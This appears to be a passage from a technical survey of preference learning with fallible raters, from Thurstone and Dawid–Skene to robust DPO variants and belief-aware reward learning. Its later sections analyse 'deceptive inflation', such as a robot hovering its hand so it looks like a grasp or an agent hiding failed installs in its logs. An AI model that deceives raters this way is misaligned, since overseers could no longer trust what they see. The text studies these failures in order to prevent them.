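When a model detects details that its raters miss, its captions can sometimes help them notice those details. Suppose the accurate caption reads "five boats, one of them half hidden behind another", and this makes some raters look again, so that only 30% still miss the fifth boat. The accurate caption then wins 66% of comparisons instead of 34%, and training favours it. This works only if raters can check the detail once they know where to look, and a false caption could just as easily lead them to mistake a boat-shaped shadow for a boat.

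## Statistical models of fallible raters

Psychologists modelled how people compare uncertain impressions, and statisticians later found ways to estimate how often each rater is wrong. Researchers now build both ideas into preference training. The resulting methods deal well with independent errors, but they fail when most raters make the same error, unless developers supply information that the labels don't contain.

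### Comparisons as noisy perceptions

Suppose a rater has to say which of two bars on a chart is taller, bar A at 11 cm or bar B at 10 cm. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that each look at an object produces an impression, which varies from one look to the next. He called this the "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural or chemical. The account also covers grey values, weights and the quality of handwriting.

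If impressions of each bar follow a bell curve, and the rater picks whichever bar gives the larger impression, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average impression of each bar, $\sigma$ is how widely the impressions spread, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two impressions. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the impressions of the two bars are uncorrelated and each has a spread of 1 cm, the rater picks the taller bar 76% of the time. With a spread of 2 cm, this falls to 64%.

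The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure, with equal spreads for all objects and a slightly different S-shaped curve. After rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. The two models would match exactly if impressions followed the skewed Gumbel distribution instead of a bell curve. In Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between the bars is 1.15 with the smaller spread and 0.57 with the larger one.

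An ordinary reward model therefore already allows for independent perceptual noise, since a noisier view produces a smaller score gap. This noise causes fewer errors as the difference between the options grows. If bar A were 5 cm taller, raters with a spread of 1 cm would almost never misjudge which bar is taller. A mistaken key press is equally likely however large the difference is, so Christiano and colleagues added a separate allowance for random answers.

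Some objects are harder to perceive than others, and this distorts the gaps that a Bradley–Terry model infers between them. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers from 1927, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in which the spread of people's impressions grows by half from A to B and again from B to C. People judge B better than A 71% of the time, and C better than B equally often, but the true difference between B and C is one and a half times that between A and B. A Bradley–Terry model would rank the specimens correctly but give both pairs the same gap, about 0.9.

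In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone calls this spread the "dispersion or ambiguity" of an object. "Ambiguity" here covers more than cases like a photograph with two valid readings, because impressions can also vary when careful viewing would settle the matter.

Thurstone's scale measures raters' average impression of an object, which can be inaccurate. If a three-dimensional effect makes bar B look 2 cm taller to everyone, their average impression of its height is 12 cm, and the formula predicts that most raters will choose B. The model fits their choices perfectly, but it contains no term for the bar's real height.

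### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Thurstone's law doesn't distinguish good raters from poor ones. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how accurate each rater is, even when nobody knows the right answers. They designed it for conflicting answers to medical questions. *Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) describes the method as the basis for many later ones.

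For photographs of boats, the Dawid–Skene method works like this:

1. Guess the true label of every photograph, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rates. The method keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake, such as answering "four" when the guess is five.
3. Estimate the true labels again, this time giving more weight to raters with low error rates. The result is a probability for each possible label.
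4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. In step 3, the probability that the true label is $c$ is proportional to

$$p(c) \times \prod_r P(\text{rater } r\text{'s answer} \mid \text{true label is } c)$$

where $p(c)$ is how common the label is. Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

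Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The most accurate rater says that a photograph shows five boats, and the other two say four. If five and four were equally likely beforehand, the two explanations compare as follows:

| True count | Probability of these three answers |
|---|---|
| Five | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 |
| Four | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |

The answer five is four times as likely to be correct as the answer four, so its probability is 0.8, although a majority vote would choose four. It would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the one rater with an accuracy of 0.9.

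The accuracies are estimated from labels on many photographs. For these three raters, majority voting initially puts the best rater's accuracy at 82% and the others' at 76%. With those estimates, the probability of "five" is only 31% when the best rater is outnumbered. As the steps repeat, this probability passes 50% in the sixth round and then slowly approaches 80%.

This works because accurate raters agree with other people more often. If two raters have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and err independently on questions with two possible answers, the share of questions on which they agree, $A_{12}$, satisfies

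$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

The best rater here agrees with each of the others on 58% of photographs, while the other two agree with each other on 52%. We can work out all three accuracies from these three rates if we assume that the raters do better than chance. Two raters would give us only one agreement rate, which many combinations of accuracies could produce.

### Difficult images and biased raters

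Dawid and Skene gave each rater the same error rates on every item. GLAD, a method that Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds the difficulty of each image. The probability that a rater is right is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rater's ability and $\beta$ is positive and larger for easier images. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, and 55% when it is 0.1. However difficult the image, this rater's accuracy never falls below 50%. GLAD can therefore describe a blurred photograph that makes people guess, but it has no setting for a half-hidden boat that leads most capable raters to the wrong answer. The item term in Chew and colleagues' measurement model can describe that case, because it can push accuracy below one half.

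In 2010, Peter Welinder and colleagues went further and modelled what each rater sees. They represent an image as a point in an abstract space of features. Each rater receives a noisy copy of that point, applies their own weights to its features and answers "yes" if the total passes their own threshold. If raters are asked whether a photograph contains a boat, one might see the boats poorly, while another sees them clearly but is reluctant to count small dinghies. The noise is independent for each rater and centred on the image's true position, so it doesn't bias all the raters in the same direction. The method also has to infer the image's position from the labels, so if all the raters overlook a boat, it will place the image where a photograph without the boat would be.

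Rodrigues and Pereira add a model of the raters to a neural network. The main part of the network predicts the true label, and an extra layer uses a small table of weights for each rater to convert this prediction into that rater's likely answer. If a rater often calls cats dogs, the table can learn that habit, so the rater's labels no longer train the main network to make the same mistake. Developers remove the extra layer after training.

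They tested this on pictures of dogs and cats with five simulated raters, one of whom answered at random and another of whom called 80% of cats dogs. They also used 1,000 photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as forests and streets, labelled by paid online workers. The workers were 69.2% accurate on average, and each photograph had about 2.5 labels. The table shows the networks' accuracy on new images:

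| How the network learned from the labels | Dogs and cats, simulated raters | Scenes, paid raters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| Labels estimated by Dawid–Skene | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| EM on the network and raters together | 80.2% | 82.7% |
| A layer with weights for each rater | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| True labels, for comparison | 84.9% | 90.0% |

The extra layer recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to simulated errors but only half of the accuracy lost to real ones. This may be because the paid workers gave fewer labels per image, or because real raters tend to confuse the same scenes.

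Rodrigues and Pereira warn that the extra layer must stay simple, because with too many adjustable weights it can explain the labels without the main network having learned the true categories. They got the best results by starting each rater's table as if the rater made no errors. The method also assumes that random or adversarial raters are not the vast majority. On a photograph that misleads 70% of people, well-meaning raters have the same effect on the labels as adversarial ones.

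### What is present and what people mention

A label can also omit something that the rater saw perfectly well. People rarely describe bananas as yellow, because bananas usually are. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, trained a network to separate what a picture contains from what people choose to mention. For a bicycle, the network estimates

$$P(\text{mentioned}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{mentioned} \mid z, \text{image}) \times P(z \mid \text{image})$$

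where $z$ is whether the bicycle is present. A bicycle in the background can then have a high probability of being there and a low probability of appearing in the caption.

The researchers trained on about 80,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. They used COCO's separate object labels only to check the results. The object most often left out of the captions appeared in them only about half as often as in the pictures. For many kinds of object, most of the unmentioned examples were small or medium-sized.

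On 73 kinds of object, separating whether an object is present from whether people mention it raised the network's average precision from 63.7 to 66.8. A score of 100 would mean that the network ranked every picture containing the object above every picture without it. A network trained on the object labels scored 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap. In another test, the method helped very little unless the probability of mentioning something could depend on the picture. For example, a fence at a football match is less worth mentioning than one between a bear and a person.

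A writer who doesn't mention a bicycle may have considered it unimportant or not noticed it, and the network treats both cases the same way. The experiment shows that a network can sometimes recover what its labels omit, because it learns what bicycles look like from pictures in which people mention them and can then recognise one in a picture where nobody did. This would work for the half-hidden boat only if enough clear photographs had accurate labels and the visible part of the boat looked sufficiently like the boats in them.

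### Simulated mistakes and suspicious labels

Fallible raters are also a problem in preference training, where researchers first studied them systematically in robot control. To compare methods quickly, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced people with simulated raters that had access to the true reward for each clip. One rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skipped pairs of bad clips, rated two clips as equal when their rewards were close, or chose at random with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. A "myopic" rater gave more weight to the end of a clip.

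Both training methods tested often did poorly with raters who gave wrong answers. Of the simulated raters, only the myopic one resembles someone who misperceives the input in a consistent way. Two myopic raters would misjudge the same clips, whereas raters who make random mistakes would misjudge different ones.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a filter for suspicious labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction is more likely to be wrong. RIME leaves such labels out, but reverses a label if the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.1%.

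When 30% of labels were wrong at random, a simulated robot trained with RIME pressed a button successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for the standard method RIME builds on. The researchers also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. With 100 of their labels, RIME trained the figure to do consecutive backflips, although nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert-written reward formula.

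Those disagreements may not all be errors, since the formula comes from the 2017 experiments, in which human feedback produced a more elegant backflip than the handwritten reward. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated mistakes may differ from those of real people. A filter like this detects labels that don't fit the general pattern, so it is poorly suited to mistakes that most raters make, which become part of the pattern. Chong and colleagues saw a similar problem with tweets, where a model's penalties distinguished correct labels from random errors but not from human errors.

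### Correcting for a known flip rate

For language models, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the training penalty so that random errors cancel out on average. Suppose each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of naming the wrong winner, and that developers know this rate. Let $\ell_{\text{rec}}$ be the usual penalty for the recorded label, and $\ell_{\text{rev}}$ the penalty if the label were reversed. The corrected penalty should have the form

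$$a\,\ell_{\text{rec}} + b\,\ell_{\text{rev}}$$

and its average over all possible flips should equal the ordinary penalty for the true label. A true label survives with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flips with probability $\varepsilon$. For the average to contain the true label's penalty exactly once, and the false label's penalty not at all, we need

$$(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a = 0$$

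Solving these two equations gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{rec}} - \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For example, suppose the model scores the true winner 1 point higher, so the ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected penalties are 0.19 and 1.44. With nine correct labels for every wrong one, the corrected penalties average 0.31, the same as the ordinary penalty on a clean dataset.

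Conservative DPO, an earlier method, adds a share of the reversed penalty, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Adding it discourages overconfidence but doesn't correct for the flips. Suppose raters who made no mistakes would choose output A 80% of the time, and flips reduce that to 74%. Conservative DPO then trains the model towards 69%, while robust DPO trains it towards the original 80%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Another model scored how positive the reviews were, from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels. The same correction helped when they trained a separate reward model first, raising the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

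In practice nobody knows the flip rate, so the researchers suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the same raters labelled the held-out data, this test will also give higher scores for agreeing with their shared errors.

Robust DPO can strengthen a shared error. In the harbour example, 70% of raters miss the fifth boat and 10% of all choices are slips, so the false caption wins 66% of comparisons. Correcting for the slips raises its share to 70%, and its lead over the accurate caption grows from 0.66 points to 0.85. The correction works as intended, since 70% of raters did believe there were four boats.

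Later work questioned the assumption that all labels are equally unreliable. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat low-quality data points separately from pairs in the wrong order. Other researchers have tried to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair or each rater.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, introduced flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) in December 2025. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong from three features of the pair: the length of the answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and the size of the gap between their scores. A simple formula, logistic regression, converts these into a flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ for the pair. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability $p$ of being the true one, the penalty is

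$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big)$$

The flip rate determines how strongly a label pushes the model. Suppose the model scores both answers equally. Ordinary DPO would then push it towards the recorded winner with a strength of 0.5. FA-DPO reduces this to 0.4 if the flip rate is 10%, and to zero if it is 50%. At 80% the strength is −0.3, so training pushes the model towards the recorded loser.

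Training alternates between the flip-rate formula and the language model. Xu and colleagues first train the language model on the labels and use what it has learned to fit the flip rates. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, this warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

In the main experiments, labels in two text datasets were flipped using a formula based on each pair's features. The table shows accuracy with 40% of labels flipped, where accuracy is the share of clean test pairs in which the trained model scored the better answer higher. ROPO, another robust method, gives less weight to uncertain pairs.

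| Dataset and model | DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 51.9% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 58.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 63.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The answers also improved. With the Llama model, GPT-4o preferred FA-DPO's answers to the starting model's in 68.5% of comparisons, against 56.1% for ordinary DPO. Robust DPO, which did well on random flips, had no consistent advantage over ordinary DPO when the flips followed a pattern.

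These results show that a method can learn errors that follow a pattern when it has the right kind of formula for them. But the researchers created the errors with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect them, although they made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the lengths of the answers. When they added no flips to UltraFeedback, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its answers won no more often than those of ordinary DPO (66.9% against 67.0%). The original UltraFeedback labels came from AI judges, so this comparison doesn't test how well the method handles human mistakes either.

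Xu and colleagues assume that people first form a correct preference and that something, such as distraction or tampering, then corrupts the label. They attribute noise to "external factors rather than inherent errors in human decisions". Misperception happens before the rater has a preference, but the formula can still describe its effect because it depends only on the probability that a label is wrong. For photographs, developers could replace answer length with the size of the smallest object or the amount of clutter.

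### A reliability for each rater

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, brought the Dawid–Skene approach into preference training. The language model takes the place of the guessed labels. If it gives the recorded winner a probability $p$ of being the true one, and the rater has a reliability of $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

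Training then treats the label as correct with weight $w$ and as reversed with weight $1-w$. Each rater's new reliability is the average $w$ of their labels. For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 20% has a weight of 0.69. At a probability of 5%, the weight is 0.32, and the label counts mostly as evidence for the other answer.

Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. An automatic judge compared the trained models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers, adjusting for length. Llama-3-8B won 41.1% of comparisons when trained with RE-PO and 36.7% when trained with ordinary DPO. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 31.8% and 28.8%. RE-PO estimated high reliability for most raters and much lower reliability for a minority. The dataset has no answer key, so that minority could include raters with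 unusual tastes.

The researchers warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. Even a good starting model doesn't fully prevent this, because DPO measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point. When training starts, each output in a pair therefore has a 50% probability of being preferred, even if a captioning model can already identify all five boats. The labels for "four" start with their raters' full reliability, and training begins to favour the false caption.

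### Why labels alone cannot reveal a shared error

All these methods rely on other labels to tell a wrong label from an unusual one. Suppose two of the three raters in the earlier example always miss the same boats. Each is still right on 60% of photographs, but they now give identical answers. The third rater is still right on 90% of photographs and still agrees with each of them on 58%.

The agreement formula assumes independent errors, so it attributes the perfect agreement between the two raters to perfect accuracy. It then puts the best rater's accuracy at 58%:

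| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the boats that the others miss | 90% | 58% |
| Misses some boats | 60% | 100% |
| Misses the same boats | 60% | 100% |

More photographs of the same kind would only make these wrong estimates more precise. The method treats the consensus as the truth, so it penalises the only rater whose labels could have corrected the error.

A model with a flip rate for each pair can describe shared errors, but the labels don't determine what that rate is. In the harbour example, the accurate caption wins 34% of comparisons. At least three explanations fit this equally well:

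| Share who would choose the accurate caption without flips | Flip rate | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 34% |
| 34% | 0% | 34% |
| 10% | 30% | 34% |

The first row is correct, since 70% of raters miss the boat. In the last row, raters prefer the false caption and 30% of labels flip the other way. In general, replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves the prediction unchanged:

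$$\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)\big)(1-p) + (1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-p)\big) = \varepsilon(1-p) + (1-\varepsilon)p$$

With a million labels, developers would know the 34% very precisely but still could not choose between the rows. Most methods choose by assuming that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, which rules out the correct explanation.

The mathematical guarantees for these methods don't solve the problem of errors that raters share, because each proof assumes accurate estimates that such errors would have corrupted. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if its flip rates are accurate, and the right flip rates if its preference model is already accurate. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds each rater's true reliability if the language model's probabilities match the true preferences.

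### Information that breaks the deadlock

**Items with known answers** let developers measure error rates directly. Suppose they photograph harbours with half-hidden boats, count the boats from the quay, and show the photographs to raters. If raters choose the wrong caption in 66 of 100 comparisons, the true error rate is probably between 57% and 75%, so most labels on such photographs are wrong. Developers can then set the flip rate in the robust formula to 66%, which reverses the majority's choice. They would need about ten times as many labels as with error-free raters, because the error rate is fairly close to one half.

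The known items must resemble the ones raters misperceive. If they all show boats in plain view, raters will label them accurately, and developers will underestimate the error rate for half-hidden boats. Developers also need to recognise which new photographs contain a half-hidden boat before they know the count. If they apply the correction to ordinary photographs, it will reverse correct labels.

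**A better-placed rater**, such as one with a sharper copy of the photograph, can expose a shared error if developers build this advantage into the method. In the three-rater example, they could fix the best rater's accuracy at 90% instead of estimating it. The best rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, which then correctly implies that each of the others is right 60% of the time. Since those two always agree, their errors can't be independent, and their labels should count as one. With the labels counted this way, the probability of five is 86% when the best rater says five and both others say four.

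The better-placed rater needs to judge only a sample, because the other raters' error rates should carry over to similar photographs. For some inputs, nobody has a better view or knows the answer. Developers may still know details of the raters' view, such as the camera angle or which part of the boat was hidden, and can use them to work out what the raters probably believed.

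## Modelling what the rater believed they saw

A rater's approval of a clip is evidence about the event the rater believed it showed. If developers know that a rater mistook a hovering hand for a grasp, they can count the approval in favour of grasping, so the label is useful even though the rater was wrong. Lang and colleagues analysed this idea mathematically in 2024, including what goes wrong when developers ignore raters' beliefs and how much they can recover by accounting for them.

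### From an observation to a learned value

In their model, something happens, the rater receives an observation of it, and the rater forms a belief. The observation is whatever reaches the rater, such as a clip from one camera. The belief is a probability for each course of events that might lie behind the observation. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a course of events $s$, $O(s)$ is the observation it produces, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability that the rater gives to $s'$ on seeing $o$, then $s$ looks to the rater as if it were worth

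$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

$G_{\text{obs}}$ is a clip's expected value under the rater's belief. Raters choose between two clips based on these expected values, as the Bradley–Terry model describes. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to an added constant) and treats it as the true value.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and a hand hovering in front of the object is worth 0. The two look the same on camera, and the rater believes "grasp" with probability 0.8. A third clip shows the hand lying idle, which everyone reads correctly and which is worth 0, so it fixes the zero of the scale. Both of the grasp-like clips then look to the rater as if they were worth

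$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

Ordinary learning scores the real grasp and the hovering hand at 8 each.

A belief of 0.8 can be reasonable at first. If 80% of the clips that look like this are real grasps, a score of 8 is right on average. Lang and colleagues show that the learned score of a policy would always equal its true value if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. But the policy changes during training. If it learns to hover every time, its clips look the same and still score 8, although their true value is now 0.

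The robot's raters had only a partial view, whereas a rater who counts four boats in the harbour photograph has seen the whole photograph and misread it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) covers both cases. In its model, a rater can receive a complete record of what happened and still hold false beliefs about it. The 2024 formula also permits this, because $B$ can be any set of probabilities, but that paper's worked examples concern missing information.

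### Two ways for training to go wrong

The main theorem of the 2024 paper describes the policies that ordinary training picks when it picks wrongly. It uses two averages. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its behaviour looks better than it is, counting cases where it looks worse as zero. Its underestimation error is the reverse. The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation and that the reward comes from unlimited comparisons. Suppose that the policy which training selects is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not get the top learned score. The selected policy must then show at least one of two faults relative to the best one:

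- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate it more, and it gets a higher learned score.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate it less, but its true value is lower. The policy gives up value to avoid looking worse than it is.

A policy's learned score minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher learned score and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation error than the best policy, less underestimation error, or both.

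The robot hand example can illustrate both faults. Suppose nine in ten attempts to grasp succeed, and raters recognise the failures, which are worth 0 points. Suppose also that, for a penalty of 1 point, the robot can turn its hand after a grasp so that the camera shows the fingers around the object.

| Behaviour | True value | Learned score | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
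| Try to grasp | 9 | 7.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Hover in front of the object | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Try to grasp, then turn the hand | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot can only grasp or hover, training selects hovering, which is deceptive inflation. If it can also turn its hand, training selects turning the hand, which is overjustification. Overjustification is much milder here because the robot loses 0.9 points instead of 9.

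Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" without implying intention. They borrow a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which a policy can meet through trial and error. The theorem also extends to direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same comparisons.

### One equation for two unknowns

Now suppose the developers know that the rater believes "grasp" with probability 0.8. They can look for values that would explain the rater's choices given that belief. If a grasp is worth $g$ and hovering is worth $h$, the comparisons with the idle hand show only that

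$$0.8g + 0.2h = 8$$

The true values, 10 for a grasp and 0 for hovering, satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and 20. A policy trained on the second pair would hover, even though the developers' model of the rater was exactly right. More comparisons from the same camera would not help, because both pairs of values predict the same choices.

With a second camera that shows the gap between the hand and the object, raters can tell the two events apart, and their choices give a separate value for each.

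The second camera doesn't even have to make raters right. Suppose that from the new angle the fingers are hard to see in a real grasp, so raters believe "grasp" with probability 0.6 when the hand holds the object and 0.8 when it hovers. Ordinary learning would score the grasp at 6 and hovering at 8, which is worse than before. But developers who know both beliefs have two equations:

$$0.6g + 0.4h = 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8g + 0.2h = 8$$

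Only $g = 10$ and $h = 0$ satisfy both. The hovering hand misleads the raters more often than the real one convinces them, but their choices still determine the true values.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version. If the belief model is correct and comparisons are unlimited, the values $\tilde G$ that fit the raters' choices are exactly those of the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

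where $c$ is a constant that affects no decision. The set that contains $G'$ is what they call the ambiguity, and a change in values belongs to it if it meets two conditions. The first ($\ker \mathbf{B}$) is that the change leaves the expected value of every observation as it was. With the single camera, lowering the value of a grasp by 1 and raising the value of hovering by 4 does this, since $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 4 = 0$. The second ($\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$) is that the change can come from giving a reward to each individual situation and adding up the rewards over time.

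The second condition can help a lot, because the same situation may occur in several sequences of events. If clips that raters understand already determine the reward for most situations, a confusing observation may leave only one reward unknown, and one equation is enough to find it.

When ambiguity remains, a correct belief model does not guarantee a better result. In one case in the paper, some of the values that fit the choices lead to even worse policies than ordinary training does. Developers would need some other basis for choosing among the values, or a policy that acts cautiously while several are possible.

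### Tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tried this on two small simulated tasks in which an agent installs software and a rater sees only the log. In one, the agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. If it suppresses error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt. In the other, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks like no attempt. The agent can switch on detailed logging to show that it succeeded, but the rater dislikes long logs.

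The researchers trained reward models on the choice probabilities of a simulated rater with a known belief. They chose four settings and compared ordinary learning with learning that takes the belief into account:

| Task and rater's belief when the log has no message | Ordinary learning | Belief-aware learning |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success; rater thinks a hidden failure 50% likely | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
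| CUDA, 10% chance of success; rater thinks a hidden failure 90% likely | Tries openly, though it will probably fail | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; rater thinks a quiet success 90% likely | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; rater thinks a quiet success 10% likely | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

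Ordinary learning failed in all four settings, and belief-aware learning found the best policy in three. The second row shows how a suspicious rater can cause overjustification. The installation had so little chance of success that the best choice was not to attempt it. But the rater would have assumed that a log that didn't mention the installation concealed a failure, so the agent attempted it anyway, without hiding the result.

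Belief-aware learning failed in the first row because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices determine only an average value for the two cases. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, where the researchers attribute the success to luck. The theory therefore predicts only the two NumPy successes, where no ambiguity remains.

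They also varied the rater's belief to see when ordinary learning would produce different behaviour. In the CUDA task, with a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for hiding a failure, the theory predicts that the agent suppresses errors unless the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. The simulations matched the predicted thresholds exactly in this task and in all but four settings of the NumPy task.

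This is a check of the mathematics more than evidence about people, because the learning method received the rater's exact belief and choice probabilities. With real raters, developers would have to estimate both.

### Small errors in the assumed belief

Estimates of what raters believe will always be a little off. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do limited damage if the correct belief model leaves no ambiguity. When the error in the assumed beliefs is at most $\rho$, and $\rho$ is small enough, the inferred values satisfy

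$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q$$

The double bars measure overall size, so halving the error in the beliefs halves the limit on the error in the values. The factor $Q$ depends on how well the beliefs separate the possible events, and it becomes large when different observations lead raters to nearly the same beliefs.

The two-camera calculation shows both sides of this. Suppose the developers have the belief about the hovering hand right, at 0.8, but misjudge how often raters recognise a real grasp from the new angle. Solving the same two equations with the wrong number gives:

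| Assumed belief in "grasp" when the grasp is real | Inferred value of a grasp | Inferred value of hovering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 10.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.70 | 12 | −8 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 40 |

An error of 0.02 has little effect. An error of 0.10 distorts the values, but the grasp still has the higher value, so training would still favour it. At 0.80 the equations contradict each other, and beyond that the order reverses and hovering appears enormously valuable. Ordinary learning would have preferred hovering by only 2 points, so a badly wrong belief model can do more harm than having no belief model. The bound does not apply here because it covers only small errors.

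### Beliefs about features

Nobody watching a robot assigns a probability to every possible sequence of joint positions, and developers could not write such a belief down. Lang and Forré replace it with a belief about features, meaning general properties that a person cares about, such as whether the hand holds the object. Each feature $\omega$ has a true strength $\lambda_\omega(s)$ in what happened, a strength $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ that the rater believes it has, and a value $R_\omega$ to the rater. The true value and the rater's feedback are then

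$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\,R_\omega \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

The rater's values are the same in both formulas, and only the strengths differ. Developers can therefore work out the values from the feedback and the believed strengths, then apply those values to the true strengths.

For the harbour captions, the relevant feature might be "gives the wrong number of boats". When every boat in a photograph is in plain view, raters score a wrong caption 2 points below a right one, so the feature is worth −2. In the harbour photograph, a rater who overlooks one of the five boats believes that "five" is wrong and scores that caption 2 points lower. Ordinary learning from this score would favour the false caption, "four". If the model includes the rater's belief, the same −2 for a wrong number explains the score. Applying that value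 to the true count puts the "four" caption 2 points behind. The true count must come from a source other than the rater.

Lang and Forré give a similar example with a person who evaluates code. The person cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. If they see four pieces of code and overlook the only security hole, their feedback is consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one, so training could end up rewarding security holes. If a fifth piece is added and the person notices a hole in it, their feedback determines the value. The misread piece then does no harm, provided the developers know how the person misread it.

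A belief model is called complete when it leaves no ambiguity. This holds if the true features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features raters believed they saw in the observations. Raters may misread many inputs, but they must sometimes notice each kind of flaw. If no rater ever noticed an extra finger in a generated image, their labels could not show how much they would mind one.

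### Covering the true belief

Developers don't have a list of the features that raters use, so they can't write down the true belief model. Lang and Forré therefore require only a model that covers the true one. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows, though it may use quite different features. A more flexible model covers more possibilities, but it is at least as ambiguous as any model it covers. If a model that covers the true one is also complete, developers can use it to infer the right values without knowing the true model.

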